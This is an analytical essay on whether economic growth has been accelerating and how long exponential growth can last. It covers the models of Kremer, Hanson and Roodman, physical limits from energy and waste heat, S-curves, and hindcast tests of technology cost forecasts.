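In a 1993 paper on population growth and technology since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why b might be positive. He combined the old idea that a larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions everyone can use without using them up, with Thomas Malthus's view that before modern times, any rise in income led to more surviving children until income fell back to subsistence.

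Suppose output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = AP^(1−λ)

The number λ measures how much land matters. Output per person is then AP^(−λ). If Malthus was right this stays at subsistence, so population can grow only as fast as better technology allows, at a rate of g_A/λ. With λ = 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. If every person has the same small chance of a useful invention, technology grows at the rate g_A = cP, where c is a constant. Putting the two together gives

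g_P = (c/λ)P

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic case with b = 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates covering a million years and got a b close to 1. Roodman reports a value of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for one version using data up to 1960. Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on world totals. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off Australia, Tasmania and the Americas from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia, which was ahead of Tasmania. This fits his theory well, but it compares only a handful of places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

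The theory also explains why the doomsday formula failed. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so better technology stops producing more inventors. Kremer allowed for this, so his theory does not predict an infinite population.

It also has to be reconciled with the finding that research gets harder as technology advances. In the idea production function of Charles Jones, the growth rate of technology falls with A^(−β). Adding this to Kremer's model changes b from 1 to

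b = 1 − βλ

If land has a weight of one third and β = 3, roughly the value for the modern American economy, then b is zero and population grows only exponentially. But if land matters less, growth still accelerates. In an illustrative model, Roodman gives natural resources a weight of 0.1, and growth keeps accelerating unless β is above 10. He estimates β at about 4 from American data, with research measured by spending. Ancient farmers surely depended on land more than a weight of 0.1 implies, but nobody knows how quickly ideas were getting harder to find in 3000 BC.

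### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Growth can also accelerate through a few separate jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson proposed that the economy usually grows at a constant percentage rate and occasionally switches to a much faster one.

If a sector that makes up 1% of an economy grows by 10% a year while everything else grows by 1%, the whole economy grows by only 1.1% at first. After about 54 years the two parts are equal in size and the economy grows by 5.5% a year. Eventually it grows by nearly 10%. The economy's growth rate rises almost tenfold even though each part's growth rate stays constant, and total output remains finite at every date.

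Hanson fitted curves of this kind to estimates of world product since two million BC. His preferred version has three modes and an extra parameter for each transition, which allows the transition to be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

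The date for industry looks oddly late, two and a half centuries after the first factories, because the transition in his fit is very gradual. In that fit, the world economy was still approaching the full industrial growth rate when he wrote. The actual doubling time then was about 15 years.

Hanson's growth-mode curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors the growth modes, because his curve has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, and extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve the fit.

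To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Farming doubled the economy about 250 times as fast as hunting did, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. For a third ratio, he compared the hunting economy's growth with that of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives next doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

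These three numbers are impressively close, but there are only three of them, and one compares brains with output. The timing is less regular. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A simpler version of Hanson's model, a plain sum of exponentials, gave dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Hanson said only that a new mode might arrive within the next century, if one is possible. Roodman points out that if the pattern kept repeating, the gaps between modes would shrink and the series would end in something close to a singularity.

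### Roodman's stochastic model

Von Foerster and his colleagues had drawn one smooth curve through history. Roodman wanted to know what range of outcomes such a process could produce when chance plays a part, since an epidemic might delay an invention by centuries and so delay everything that depends on it. In simplified form, his model for gross world product Y is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

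The first term is the return on what people reinvest, and it rises with the size of the economy if B is above 0. The second, δ, represents decay and is usually negative. Shocks compound because an economy that has a lucky century is larger afterwards, so it grows faster.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. He then ran the model forward from 2019. Output reached infinity in almost every run, and the median year was 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. When he added rough figures going back a million years, he got 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used one observation per decade or one per year for the period since 1950. For population alone, the median was 2175.

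Roodman thinks the result challenges economists who treat constant growth as normal, though he does not believe that output will be infinite in 2047. In Solow's model, growth is steady because the modeller assumes that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. If technology, capital and population all depend on output, growth either dies away or accelerates unless the parameters balance exactly. On this view, the steady American growth of the last two centuries needs a special explanation.

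Roodman acknowledges that his model fails in several ways. If it were correct, its errors in predicting each observation from the previous one would be random. But growth exceeded its predictions by increasing amounts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fell short by increasing amounts from 1960 on. The model does even worse with income per person, where the fitted curve typically explodes before 6600 BC. When he ran the model from a starting point a million years ago, it gave a 98% chance that our ancestors' growth would never take off.

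An infinite result also means that the equation leaves out something that will eventually matter. Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. In that simulation, output accelerated as before, then resources collapsed and output fell to almost nothing. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could grow much faster, perhaps through artificial intelligence, or collapse.

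### How good are the ancient data?

All of these fits depend on figures for periods when nobody was counting. The most widely used estimates of premodern population come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, which drew on Roman and Chinese censuses and on the number of people each kind of farming could feed. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes their verdict: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other scholars' totals rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this is weak confirmation because many of those scholars copied or adjusted the same earlier figures.

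One group of researchers puts the uncertainty in population estimates at 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Errors of that size matter little for the total rise since the Stone Age, but they make the growth rates in between unreliable. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population rose from 170 million in AD 1 to 265 million in 1000, or about 0.04% a year. If the true figure for AD 1 was 75% higher, the population shrank over those thousand years.

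World product is harder still to estimate, because it also requires a figure for income. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and earlier. For later periods, he assumed that income rose and fell with population between the few dates for which the economic historian Angus Maddison made estimates. That assumption fails for the Black Death, after which historians think the survivors in Europe became richer because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, average income drops slightly between 1300 and 1400. Brad DeLong, whose figures Hanson used, estimated ancient incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By his method, income per person rose by more than a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimated that it fell by 3%.

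Roodman tested whether such errors could change his answer by adjusting all the old figures, the oldest by the most. Lowering them moved the explosion from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. This suggests that errors that all run in the same direction have little effect on the date. The test doesn't cover errors that differ from one century to the next, and those are the errors that could create or hide an acceleration before 1700.

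### Garfinkel's case for a single break

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the figures are too weak to show that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Without those earlier centuries, the evidence for a general law of accelerating growth is just that growth is much faster now than it used to be.

A single jump in the growth rate can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose population grew by 0.05% a year until 1750 and by 1% a year afterwards, with no acceleration in either period. Growth is then faster when the population is larger, so a regression of growth on size gives a positive b. Extended forward, the fitted curve reaches infinity in finite time, even though growth was only exponential in both periods. Distinguishing a single jump from continuous acceleration would require knowing whether the growth rate was rising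 between, say, 5000 BC and AD 1500, and the data for that period are close to useless.

In the discussion that followed his essay, Garfinkel considered whether history might consist of three exponential modes, as Hanson thought, or three S-curves, each slowing down until a breakthrough started the next. He found it more likely that growth in each era was irregular, under a rough ceiling that rose when the era changed. He had also gathered radiocarbon evidence that population growth sped up separately in several regions as people there took up farming. This suggests distinct episodes rather than one smooth worldwide acceleration.

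Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size (b = 1), although any b above 0 leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel's wording of the hyperbolic hypothesis, in which growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output, was too loose for any data to refute, and that a proper test needs an explicit statistical model. Both points are fair, but Roodman's own model did poorly when he tested it. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be at least as high as it was. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over.

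In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems right for the whole record. For the centuries before 1700 alone, Garfinkel's argument is stronger, because a theory needs better evidence than figures that might have the wrong sign.

### What the slowdown since about 1970 changes

By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. Since then it has grown by a little over 3% a year, whereas hyperbolic growth would have sped up. If size drives growth, it makes more sense to measure the record in doublings than in years. In Roodman's data the economy doubled about 15 times between 10,000 BC and 2019, and more than two of those doublings came after 1970. The slowdown therefore covers about a seventh of the record, and the part with by far the best data. This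 makes it harder to dismiss as another pause, even though it has lasted only fifty years out of 12,000.

By the formula T = 1/(bg₀), which is only a rough guide, an explosion in 2047, Roodman's date, would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019 if b = 0.55. The actual rate was about 3%, which moves the explosion to around 2080, and every further decade without acceleration delays it further. The slowdown also fits Kremer's theory, because population growth has halved since the 1960s and fewer new people mean fewer new inventors. Acceleration could resume if something other than people began to produce ideas, which is why some economists think AI could bring explosive growth.

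Hanson expected growth to rise toward 11.6% a year, a doubling time of about six years, but the economy took 19 years to double after 2000. This counts against his estimate of the industrial mode, but it is weak evidence about the next mode, which would start as a tiny part of the economy and would not show in world totals until shortly before it took over. His forecast is therefore hard to refute, and a forecaster who takes it seriously should look for small sectors that double very quickly and keep doing so as they grow.

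The slowdown is consistent with Garfinkel's view. If the industrial revolution was a single break, growth could stay near its present rate or decline as its sources run out. Roodman gives 2.5% a year as the upper end of the conventional view. At that rate, the world economy in 2100 would be about six times its present size.

The chance of another break depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts in years or in doublings of the economy. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions count as two breaks in 12,000 years, a constant rate per year gives about a 1% chance of another by 2100. The same two breaks occurred in about 15 doublings. Even at 2.5% annual growth, the economy would double between two and three times by 2100, so a constant rate per doubling gives a nearly 30% chance of another break. Two events are far too few to show which rate has been constant, or whether either has.

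## How long can exponential growth last?

The next break in the growth rate could also be a slowdown. An economy that needs matter and energy would outgrow the galaxy's resources within a few thousand years at 2% annual growth, so growth at that rate has to end. It is harder to say whether this limit helps forecast the next century.

### Six world economies per atom

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) compares two charts of the world economy. The first starts in 1950 and shows an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale, so readers may be inclined to extend it. The second uses the same data but starts in 5000 BC, and its line rises slowly for thousands of years before turning nearly vertical. Growth of a few percent a year looks normal on the first chart but like a brief exception on the second.

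He then asked how long the exception could last, following an argument by Hanson. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would have multiplied by

1.02^8200 = e^(8200 × 0.0198) ≈ e^162.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷⁰

Karnofsky estimated the number of atoms in the Milky Way by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 9 × 10⁴² kg, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg. This gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so each atom would have to support six economies the size of today's. Karnofsky rounded the number of atoms up to 10⁷⁰, which gives three economies per atom. Nobody could fetch more atoms from other galaxies in that time, even at the speed of light.

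The date hardly depends on the number of atoms. A galaxy with a thousand times as many would allow only 350 more years of growth. The growth rate matters much more. The economy reaches the same size after about 16,300 years at 1% and 5,500 years at 3%.

Karnofsky described three ways the present growth rate could end. In stagnation, growth fades as the economy nears its maximum size. In an explosion, growth speeds up, perhaps because AI or digital copies of people greatly increase the number of minds at work, and the economy reaches its limits sooner. The economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends growth or kills everyone. He thought an explosion more likely than stagnation because it would continue the acceleration in Roodman's data, so this part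 of his view depends on the disputed evidence for that acceleration.

Growth can also continue after it stops being exponential. Suppose the economy grew each year by a fixed amount equal to 2% of today's output. Its growth rate would fall to 1% after fifty years and keep falling, but people would continue to get richer. After 8,200 years the economy would be 165 times its present size, which is not obviously physically impossible.

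### Murphy's calculation for energy

The limits come sooner for energy. In Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy started from world energy use of 12 terawatts (trillion watts) and assumed growth of 2.3% a year. American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but 2.3% is convenient because it multiplies energy use by ten every century.

He first covered all the world's land with solar panels that turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity, then relaxed one constraint after another.

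| Source of energy | Power (terawatts) | Years until demand reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on all land, 20% efficient | 7,000 | 275 |
| Perfect panels on all land | 34,000 | 345 |
| Perfect panels on land and sea | 122,000 | 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,350 |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 2,450 |

Perfect panels would produce five times as much energy as the first ones, but would allow only 70 more years of growth. UC San Diego reports that Murphy later repeated the calculation starting from 18 terawatts and still found that energy use would match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years, and the Sun's total output in about 1,300.

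The last row of the table is impossible, because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across and nobody could collect energy from all of it in 2,450 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated where the speed of light would end exponential growth. A society that has spread through a sphere of radius X can extend that radius no faster than the speed of light, c, so the volume grows by at most 3c/X a year. This falls below 2% once the radius passes 150 light-years. By their method, energy use that grows by 2% a year reaches that point in about 2,100 years. After that, the society could keep expanding, but its percentage growth would fall.

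### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion would free people from sunlight, but it would not remove the limit on Earth. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so extra heat warms the surface until radiation balances it again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula that one can write as

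ΔT = T₀[(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), F is the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the waste heat. Q is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre. But if energy use grows exponentially, so does Q.

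| Warming from waste heat alone | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 440 | 190 |
| 6°C | 630 | 270 |
| 42°C | 840 | 370 |
| 85°C (water boils) | 930 | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C, a planet like Earth may begin to lose its water to space. They conclude that such a planet becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years if its energy use grows by around 1% a year. Murphy's own estimate of the time to boiling, in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, is a little over 400 years.

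Better engineering would delay the limits only a little. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat for the same use, every date in the right-hand column would be one century later. Solar power adds less heat, since it mostly uses energy that would have warmed the planet anyway. Panels still add some because they absorb light that the ground and clouds would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black panels, this is about 30% of the power they collect. But a planet covered in them would still be about 27°C warmer, and it would have no more sunlight to collect. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) points out that the heat might lead a civilization to spread out in space, where it could get rid of heat more easily.

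These dates assume that energy use keeps growing exponentially, but it is unclear from the recent record whether it has been doing so. World energy use rose from about 5 terawatts in 1965 to 20 in 2024. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, found that linear growth of 0.24 terawatts a year fits this period as well as exponential growth of 2.01% a year. After another century, energy use would reach about 45 terawatts with linear growth and about 150 with exponential growth. If growth is linear, waste heat would take some 900,000 years to boil water.

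Nachtrieb and Smith worry about the opposite case. AI's electricity use has recently grown by about 15% a year, and if all energy use grew that fast, the Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. But AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly a quarter of a percent of all energy. At 15% growth, AI would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, and the 67 years would begin only after that. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons why AI's growth might slow first, including expensive electricity and more efficient computing.

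Murphy acknowledged that his assumptions were flawed, and he expected growth in energy use to slow as population levelled off. He wanted to show that this growth must end, and he argued that economic growth must end with it.

### Can value grow without more matter or energy?

The economy might keep growing after energy use has stopped growing, if people keep finding better uses for the same resources. For example, a better song needs no more electricity than a worse one.

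More efficient machines would provide some of this growth, but physics limits their efficiency. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* gives the example of a heat engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature, which can turn at most 80% of its heat into work. Murphy therefore thought that even doubling the efficiency of power plants was probably impractical. An economy that grew by 2% a year on a fixed supply of energy would have to double the value it got from each unit of energy every 35 years, and after five centuries it would need 20,000 times as much. Nearly all of that increase would have to come from people placing a higher value on what the energy was used to produce.

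In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepted that people might conceivably discover an experience so good that the market valued it at 10⁷¹ times everything the world now produces in a year. To show how strange this would be, he imagined that the best second of someone's life was worth a year of world output, that a year could be made up entirely of such seconds, and that one person lived such a year for every atom in the galaxy. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. (He counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still.

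Karnofsky concluded that such an economy would need beings very different from us. He expected that if people learned how to arrange matter to produce that much value, they would approach the limit quickly rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. The burden of proof seems to lie with those who expect the trend to continue, since it is only a couple of centuries old.

His reply is convincing about value but less so about official statistics. Statisticians measure long-run growth by comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the results. If people preferred each year's goods to the last year's by 2%, the series could reach 10⁷⁰ times today's level even if no one valued any single experience as much as 10⁷⁰ of today's economies. Karnofsky excluded this possibility by stipulating that growth must mean 2% more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable. A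 forecaster who only wants to extend the statistical series can't rely on his argument, although the series would then be a poor measure of how well people lived.

### Does a distant limit matter now?

Some readers accepted the argument but asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky replied in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that far more people may live in the distant future than in the next few generations, so anything that affects them matters a great deal. He added that thinking in long periods makes it easier to see how unusual the present is, and so to take strange forecasts seriously.

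Neither answer gives a reason to expect growth to end this century. If growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance that it ends within a hundred years would be just over 1%. If energy use had to stop growing within 400 years, the same assumption would give 25%. The assumption is crude, but it shows that a distant ceiling implies little about the next few decades. The argument does rule out treating 2% growth as a permanent law, so a forecaster who expects it to last to 2126 needs evidence about its causes, such as the number of researchers and how hard new ideas are to find.

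A limit may be near even when most of a resource is still unused. On Murphy's path, people would be using only a tenth of the available sunlight a century before they used all of it.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling, but early on the slowdown can be too small to detect. When a quantity on a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 1%, for example from 10% a year to 9.9%. Measurement errors and normal variation between years would hide a change that small.

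Suppose two technologies both start at 1 with an early growth rate r of 0.1, or about 10% a year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 5% |
| 50 | 129 | 146 | 12% |
| 60 | 288 | 388 | 26% |
| 80 | 749 | 2,297 | 67% |
| 100 | 957 | 6,878 | 86% |

After forty years, both technologies have improved more than fiftyfold, and they still differ by only 5%. Telling them apart is even harder than the table suggests, because nobody knows r exactly. With r = 0.0988, the curve with the higher ceiling stays within 2% of the curve with the lower ceiling for all forty years. A forecaster with data accurate to 2% could therefore still be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of ten.

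### Modis against Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that exponential trends in computing and other technologies would bring extremely rapid change, which he called the singularity, by about 2045. The physicist Theodore Modis replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that all such trends are the early parts of S-curves.

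Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which he considered obvious to anyone. A process that has just begun to depart visibly from its exponential therefore has about a sevenfold increase left. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help with a trend that shows no departure yet, whose ceiling could be ten or a million times higher. Modis argued that a process below a tenth of its ceiling cannot have a serious effect on society, and he compared it to a seedling that a rabbit might eat. He supported this with the cases of US oil, chips and world population, but in each he had to choose both the ceiling and the moment when the effects became serious.

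His own fits show how unstable the ceilings are. An S-curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off at roughly 10 billion people, while one fitted to population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%.

Forecasts based on S-curves have sometimes been accurate. Modis used deaths up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all American deaths. It did so in the mid-1990s, before better drugs reduced its share. His forecasts for technology and economic growth did worse. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33%, but by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people used the internet. He thought the number of transistors on a processor could rise at most eightfold from its level in about 2012. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion, while Apple's M3 Max of 2023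 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it averaged about 2.5% a year over the next decade and didn't steadily decline.

According to Modis, Kurzweil answered the S-curve argument by arguing that when one technology levels off, another replaces it and starts a new S-curve, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. If each new technology improves performance tenfold over twenty years, overall performance grows by about 12% a year even though each technology saturates. Kurzweil accepted that overall performance must level off too, but only after the singularity, too late to affect his forecast.

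Modis replied that the stack itself follows a larger S-curve. If there is any physical limit, he will eventually be right, but we can't tell from this when growth will slow. Overall growth slows only when new technologies arrive more slowly or bring smaller gains, and Modis is right that no number of past replacements guarantees another. Still, the history of chips suggests that Kurzweil has the better argument about the shape of growth in the near future. Engineers' knowledge of the technologies now in the laboratory is better evidence than either man's curve.

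### Malthus and *The Limits to Growth*

Forecasters have also tried to estimate ceilings from the supply of food and raw materials. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus supposed that population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, as it had in North America, while food production rises by at most a fixed amount in the same time. Starting from 7 million people in Britain, he calculated that a century of unchecked growth would give 112 million people and food for only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and vice to hold population down to what the food supply could support, and most people to stay poor.

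Great Britain had 37 million people in 1901, close to Malthus's limit, but they were much better off than their great-grandparents. They imported much of their food, and their birth rate was falling. Worldwide, population has grown about eightfold since 1800, while food per person has risen. Malthus had treated how fast farmers could raise output and how people respond to better living standards as roughly fixed, but both changed. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), by a historian of the ancient world, adds that Malthus wrote at the start of a burst of growth that he took for a permanent tendency, but that each society has gone through only once, when deaths fall before births do.

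Malthus's reasoning fits farming societies better, since population pressure did often lower wages. But according to the ACOUP post, even these societies could take centuries to reach the population ceiling, and a plague, an invasion or a new farming method often came first. Some gains also lasted after population caught up. A Roman town with an aqueduct and cheap pottery was a better place to live than one without them, even if its people ate no more.

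*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, replaced Malthus's two series with a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, which kept existing relationships unchanged, industrial output peaked early in the twenty-first century and then fell steeply as resources became harder to extract. Population fell later. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, growth lasted longer, until pollution stopped it.

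The book also calculated how long known reserves would last. If R is the reserve, D is this year's use and use grows at rate r, the reserve runs out after

t = ln(1 + rR/D) / r

Known oil reserves in 1970 would have lasted 31 years at constant use, or 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year. At that growth rate, reserves five times as large would have lasted 50 years. *The Limits to Growth* offered the 20-year figure as an illustration, though people often cite it as a failed prediction that oil would run out by about 1990. The book included the larger reserve to allow for expected discoveries. Still, even the 50 years have passed without oil running out. The world has burned more than twice the reserves known in 1970, and today's known reserves are over three times as large as they were then, because higher prices and better drilling made more oil worth extracting. Oil use also grew much more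 slowly than 3.9% a year after the price rises of the 1970s.

Critics at the University of Sussex made a related objection in 1973, showing that small but continuous improvements in resource supply, recycling and pollution control could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely. Their result depends on those improvements continuing to compound, which is itself an extrapolation. Limits based on reserves or crop yields depend on the technology of the time, so they can change a lot. The heat limit is firmer because no invention changes how much heat a surface must radiate at a given temperature. People can avoid it only by using less energy on Earth.

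Later data have fit *The Limits to Growth* better than its reputation suggests. The Australian researcher Graham Turner found in 2008 that the years from 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run well. Gaya Herrington, using data up to about 2019, found the closest match with two other scenarios. One doubles the initial resources and still ends in collapse, while the other assumes exceptionally fast technical progress and ends in a much milder decline. Growth stops in both within a couple of decades of her data. But the scenarios had hardly separated by then, so she could not determine which one the world was following, much as forty years of data cannot separate two S-curves. The scenarios diverge sharply in the 2020s and 2030s, so data from the next fifteen years should test the model better than data from the first fifty did.

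## How accurate have extrapolated trends proved?

Forecasters can test an extrapolation without waiting decades for the outcome. In **hindcasting**, they fit a trend to only the earlier part of a record, extend it, and measure how far it misses the later part. A single success may be luck, so the most informative tests apply the same rule to many records.

### The costs of 62 technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They went through each record year by year, fitting several formulas to the data before that year and forecasting the years after it.

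Two of the formulas did best. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = C₀e^(−mt) (Moore) and C = Bx^(−w) (Wright)

Here C is the cost of one unit, t is time, x is the total number of units ever made, and the other letters are constants. With w = 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%.

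Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's because production also grew exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law with exponent w becomes Moore's law, with costs falling at rate m = wg. We therefore can't tell from the records whether costs fell because time passed or because production increased. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A third formula, which combined them, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

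Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put household costs in 2020 at roughly 5 to 24 cents, depending on the country, so the 2020 forecast was somewhat optimistic.

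### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which every shock lasts:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock. To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average change over the last m years. The expected squared error is then proportional to

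τ + τ²/m

The first term reflects the accumulation of shocks. The second reflects error in the estimated drift, which recurs every year. For a twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from estimating the drift poorly. With 33 yearly changes, the second term falls to 12.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of data and looking up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks. A year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another of the same kind, and a model that allowed for this fitted the errors well.

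They also varied the amount of past data from 4 to 16 years, which directly tests whether growth rates are stationary. If the drift and the size of the shocks are constant, using more data should always make forecasts more accurate, but if they keep changing, old data should make forecasts worse. Errors shrank about as much as they should with constant drift, so the technologies as a group were roughly consistent with stationary growth rates, even though several had clear structural breaks. On forecasts of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, but few records were long enough to test this well.

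The sample makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. But expert judgement was not obviously better. American experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

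### Solar power after 2013

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a forecast of about $0.30 for 2023, with a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.26. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The central forecast was good, but the range was wide enough to include a 50% rise in price.

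According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, outcomes for renewable energy have mostly fallen within the 95% ranges of trend forecasts, while the large economic models behind climate policy long overestimated costs by a wide margin. Farmer co-wrote all the main studies described here, so tests by other researchers would be welcome, though nobody disputes that solar power became much cheaper.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that even a reliable trend in total cost can mislead when only part of that cost is falling. Since 1990, the price of solar modules and the cost of installing them have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more and more slowly. They forecast that wind power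 will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35, a floor that simply extending the trend in total cost would miss.

The choice between Moore's and Wright's laws will also start to matter when growth in production slows. This has to happen before about 2036, when solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy at present growth rates. Moore's law gives a solar power cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 because it ties the fall in costs to production.

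### American income since 1929

In 1995, Charles Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who drew a straight line through the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have missed by about 5%, despite the Depression, a world war and the arrival of computers. Fernald and Jones (2014) drew a similar chart for 1870 to 2012, and income stayed close to a line rising by 1.95% a year. Conversable Economist's *The remarkable steadiness of US economic growth* (2023) reproduces a more recent version.

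The fit is less exact in revised data. Income per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Extending the earlier rate from 1929 would have underestimated income per person in 2007 by about 30%. That is still a good forecast over 78 years, since a forecast of no growth would have been 82% too low.

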